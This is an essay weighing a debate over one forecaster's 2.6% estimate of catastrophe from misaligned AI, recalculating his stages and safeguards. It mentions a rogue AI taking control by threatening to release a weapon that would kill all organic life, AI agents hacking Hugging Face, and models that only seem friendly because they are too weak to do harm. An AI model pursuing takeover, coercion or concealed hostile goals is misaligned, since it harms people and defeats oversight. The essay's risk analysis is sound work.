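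Now suppose that further work succeeds 90% of the time if alignment is easy and 30% if it is hard. A forecaster who forgets that current methods have failed will give it 75%, close to Adelstein's figure. The correct probability is 45%, which raises Adelstein's total to 4.8%. His 70% would be correct if further work succeeded 63% of the time even when alignment was hard. He could believe that, since a clear failure of current methods might bring far more people and money to the problem. However, his estimate must also include the chance that developers choose to use the new methods, which a paraphrase he approved makes part of the stages. Harms warns that competition may stop them if the methods are costly.

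### Shutting AI down

Adelstein expects an AI that could take over to have had weaker predecessors with similar aims, some of which would cause disasters bigger than Chernobyl. He thinks people would then probably ban the technology. Harms lists five things this requires: the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, join forces against it, win, and keep the technology banned more or less permanently. He then quotes Adelstein's remark that five stages at 80% each multiply to about one in three, and calls the 60% "insanely overconfident".

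Here Harms does what he accuses Adelstein of doing. The five requirements are closely connected, since a world that has united and won a fight against an AI is unusually likely to enforce a ban afterwards. The last requirement is also too strict, because in the paraphrase Adelstein approved, the ban only has to slow development until somebody solves alignment. For all five to have a 60% chance of being met, each would need a probability of about 90%, given the ones before it, and someone who expects strong public reactions could defend that. Still, if the chance of meeting all five is one in three, Adelstein's total rises to 4.4%.

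A commenter in the LessWrong discussion replied to Harms that, as a matter of logic, if catastrophe requires many things to go wrong, survival requires only one of them to go right, so the case for survival should be a list of alternatives. This is true of the five safeguards, but a single safeguard can still have several requirements. A building with five fire exits is safe if any of them works, but each exit may need an unlocked door, a clear corridor and working lights.

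Adelstein's safeguards also overlap here. His 10% chance that superintelligence is never built includes the possibility of a global ban, which he might be counting again as a shutdown. His near misses include researchers using interpretability tools to discover that a model's goal is to kill everyone, but those tools were also among his reasons for expecting further work to solve alignment. If they have failed to make AI safe, they may also be less likely to provide a warning. A crude failure would instead make a warning more likely, because it would be hard to fix and easy to see.

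The rest of this dispute is about how people would react to an AI disaster. Adelstein cites the reaction against nuclear power after Chernobyl, and Harms replies that countries kept running nuclear plants and are still building them. Harms expects governments to respond to a disaster by shutting down civilian research and racing one another with state-controlled projects. Adelstein told him that a sufficient warning might be the first murder by an AI, or an AI running a long-standing criminal enterprise. The hack of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents was neither, so the lack of a worldwide ban since then is only weak evidence against Adelstein's 60% estimate.

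Harms also doubts the last safeguard. Adelstein relies on it partly because an AI might be unable to develop the necessary weapons without people noticing its experiments. But by this stage, either no alarming sign has appeared or people have failed to act on one, so discovery offers less protection. This doesn't affect Adelstein's other reason, that there may be no cheap technology for killing everyone. Removing the safeguard altogether would raise his total only to 3.2%.

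### Middling numbers and missing routes

The numbers do not support Harms's charge that Adelstein chose middling estimates. Adelstein gives his five stages towards catastrophe probabilities of 90%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 80%, which multiply to 2.6%. That is suspiciously close to the 3.1% that five estimates of 50% would give, but a pull towards 50% would have made his three low estimates too *high*. If he had moved each estimate a quarter of the way to 50%, undoing this would lower his total to 1.6%, leaving the 90% unchanged because it would otherwise exceed 100%. As with Carlsmith's low figures, caution cannot explain why Adelstein gave the second stage 30% if it deserves 95%.

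The charge that Adelstein omitted some routes to disaster is stronger. Harms mentions people misusing AI, humanity gradually losing influence to systems that outcompete it, and dangers that nobody has thought of. Adelstein includes misuse in a separate estimate of roughly 8% for extinction or permanent disempowerment through AI in ways other than misalignment. Adding this would bring the combined risk to nearly 11%, but he excludes it from the 2.6% because that figure covers only misaligned AI. Harms replies that the book's title predicts everyone's death without specifying the cause. In a footnote, he admits that this comes close to defending a broader claim than the book's main one.

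A harder case for Adelstein is a takeover by a single misaligned system in a world where most are aligned. The approved paraphrase of his second safeguard is that the "large majority" of powerful systems will be aligned. Harms argues that one rogue could still take control if attack is easier than defence, for example by threatening to release a weapon that would kill all organic life. The alignment safeguards save 82% of all futures, so even a 3.2% chance of such a takeover within those futures would double Adelstein's estimate. He could answer that the aligned majority would help people stop the rogue, but this would only make a chance as high as 3.2% less likely and would not justify zero.

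### Asking what the safeguards require

Adelstein's figures imply a 97.4% chance of avoiding catastrophe from misaligned AI. Restating his numbers as reasons for survival cannot test that estimate, for the same reason that Carlsmith's 5% and 95% had to agree. A better test is to ask what must happen for each major safeguard to work, as Harms did for shutdown.

Alignment by default might require that training produce the intended aims, that those aims persist as the system becomes more capable, and that every important developer train with enough care. Alignment through further work might require that researchers find a method in time, that developers adopt it, and that it keep working on systems smarter than any they tested. If each of these six requirements has an 80% chance of being met, an invented but unremarkable figure, each alignment safeguard has a 51% chance of working. With Harms's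 figure of one in three for shutdown, and Adelstein's first and last figures unchanged, the chance of catastrophe is 11.5%.

The chance of survival has dropped by nine percentage points because the safeguards are now divided into separate requirements. Adelstein may have missed some requirements when he judged each safeguard as a whole, or the new list may include some that aren't necessary. For instance, one careless developer may do no lasting harm if everybody else's systems are safe.

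### Which changes matter most

The table recalculates Adelstein's estimate under several changes, leaving his other numbers alone unless it says otherwise.

| Change | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 2.6% |
| Further alignment work has a 45% chance of success | 4.8% |
| Shutdown has a one in three chance of success | 4.4% |
| A rogue has a 3% chance of taking over where most systems are aligned | 5.0% |
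| All three of these changes | 10% |
| Alignment by default has no chance of success | 8.6% |
| Neither kind of alignment has any chance of success | 29% |

The first three changes follow from questions about method: whether a probability accounted for earlier failures, whether a safeguard had hidden requirements, and whether the chain left out a route. Those questions don't determine the values of 45%, one in three and 3%, so Adelstein could accept the questions but choose milder corrections. With these values, his estimate quadruples and reaches the 10% given by the philosopher Toby Ord. Harms thinks that Adelstein, by his own standards, ought to be closer to Ord.

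The last two changes depend on a disagreement about AI. Harms believes that no existing system is aligned and that models mostly seem friendly because they are too weak to do serious harm. He cites Microsoft's chatbot Sydney, the flattery of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and xAI's Grok. Adelstein partly conceded this, telling him that earlier models were not so much nice as simply "weren't agentic". But in the comments Harms called Anthropic's Claude "shockingly good at behaving in nice ways", and 1a3orn accused him of changing the standard from behaving decently to having solved all of ethics. Choosing between one alignment stage and two does not settle how well good behaviour in today's models predicts the behaviour of much more capable ones.

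Adelstein also defended his estimate to Liron Shapira, who puts the risk at 50%, in *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%*, a Doom Debates podcast episode released on 10 February 2026. Shapira challenged the chain as a multiple-stage fallacy and was not convinced by the low figure. However, he said in a comment under *Bentham’s Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* that he had been unable during the debate to pin down what was wrong with the stages the way Harms had. Much of the episode instead concerns whether a friendly personality can control a powerful planning system underneath it.

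Adelstein has a good defence against the general charge. His safeguards cover fairly different subjects, including how training works, how governments respond to disasters and what weapons are physically possible. A forecaster can be wrong about one without being wrong about all of them. He assigned several probabilities well away from 50%, gave reasons for them, and changed one when he learned something new. Even if both kinds of alignment were certain to fail, his other figures would leave a 71% chance of avoiding catastrophe. The corrections therefore weaken his case against near-certain doom much less than they weaken his 2.6% estimate.

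But most of that 71% comes from people never building superintelligence or shutting it down. Harms counts both as agreement with the book, whose claim is about what will happen *if* anyone builds it. He would replace the five stages with two questions: whether humanity builds superintelligence without stopping in time, and whether things turn out well if it does. Adelstein's figures give 85% for the first and a 3% chance of catastrophe for the second. Harms thinks anyone who gives a chance below 5% on the second question is overconfident or uninformed. With the three corrections in the table, Adelstein's answer would be 12%.
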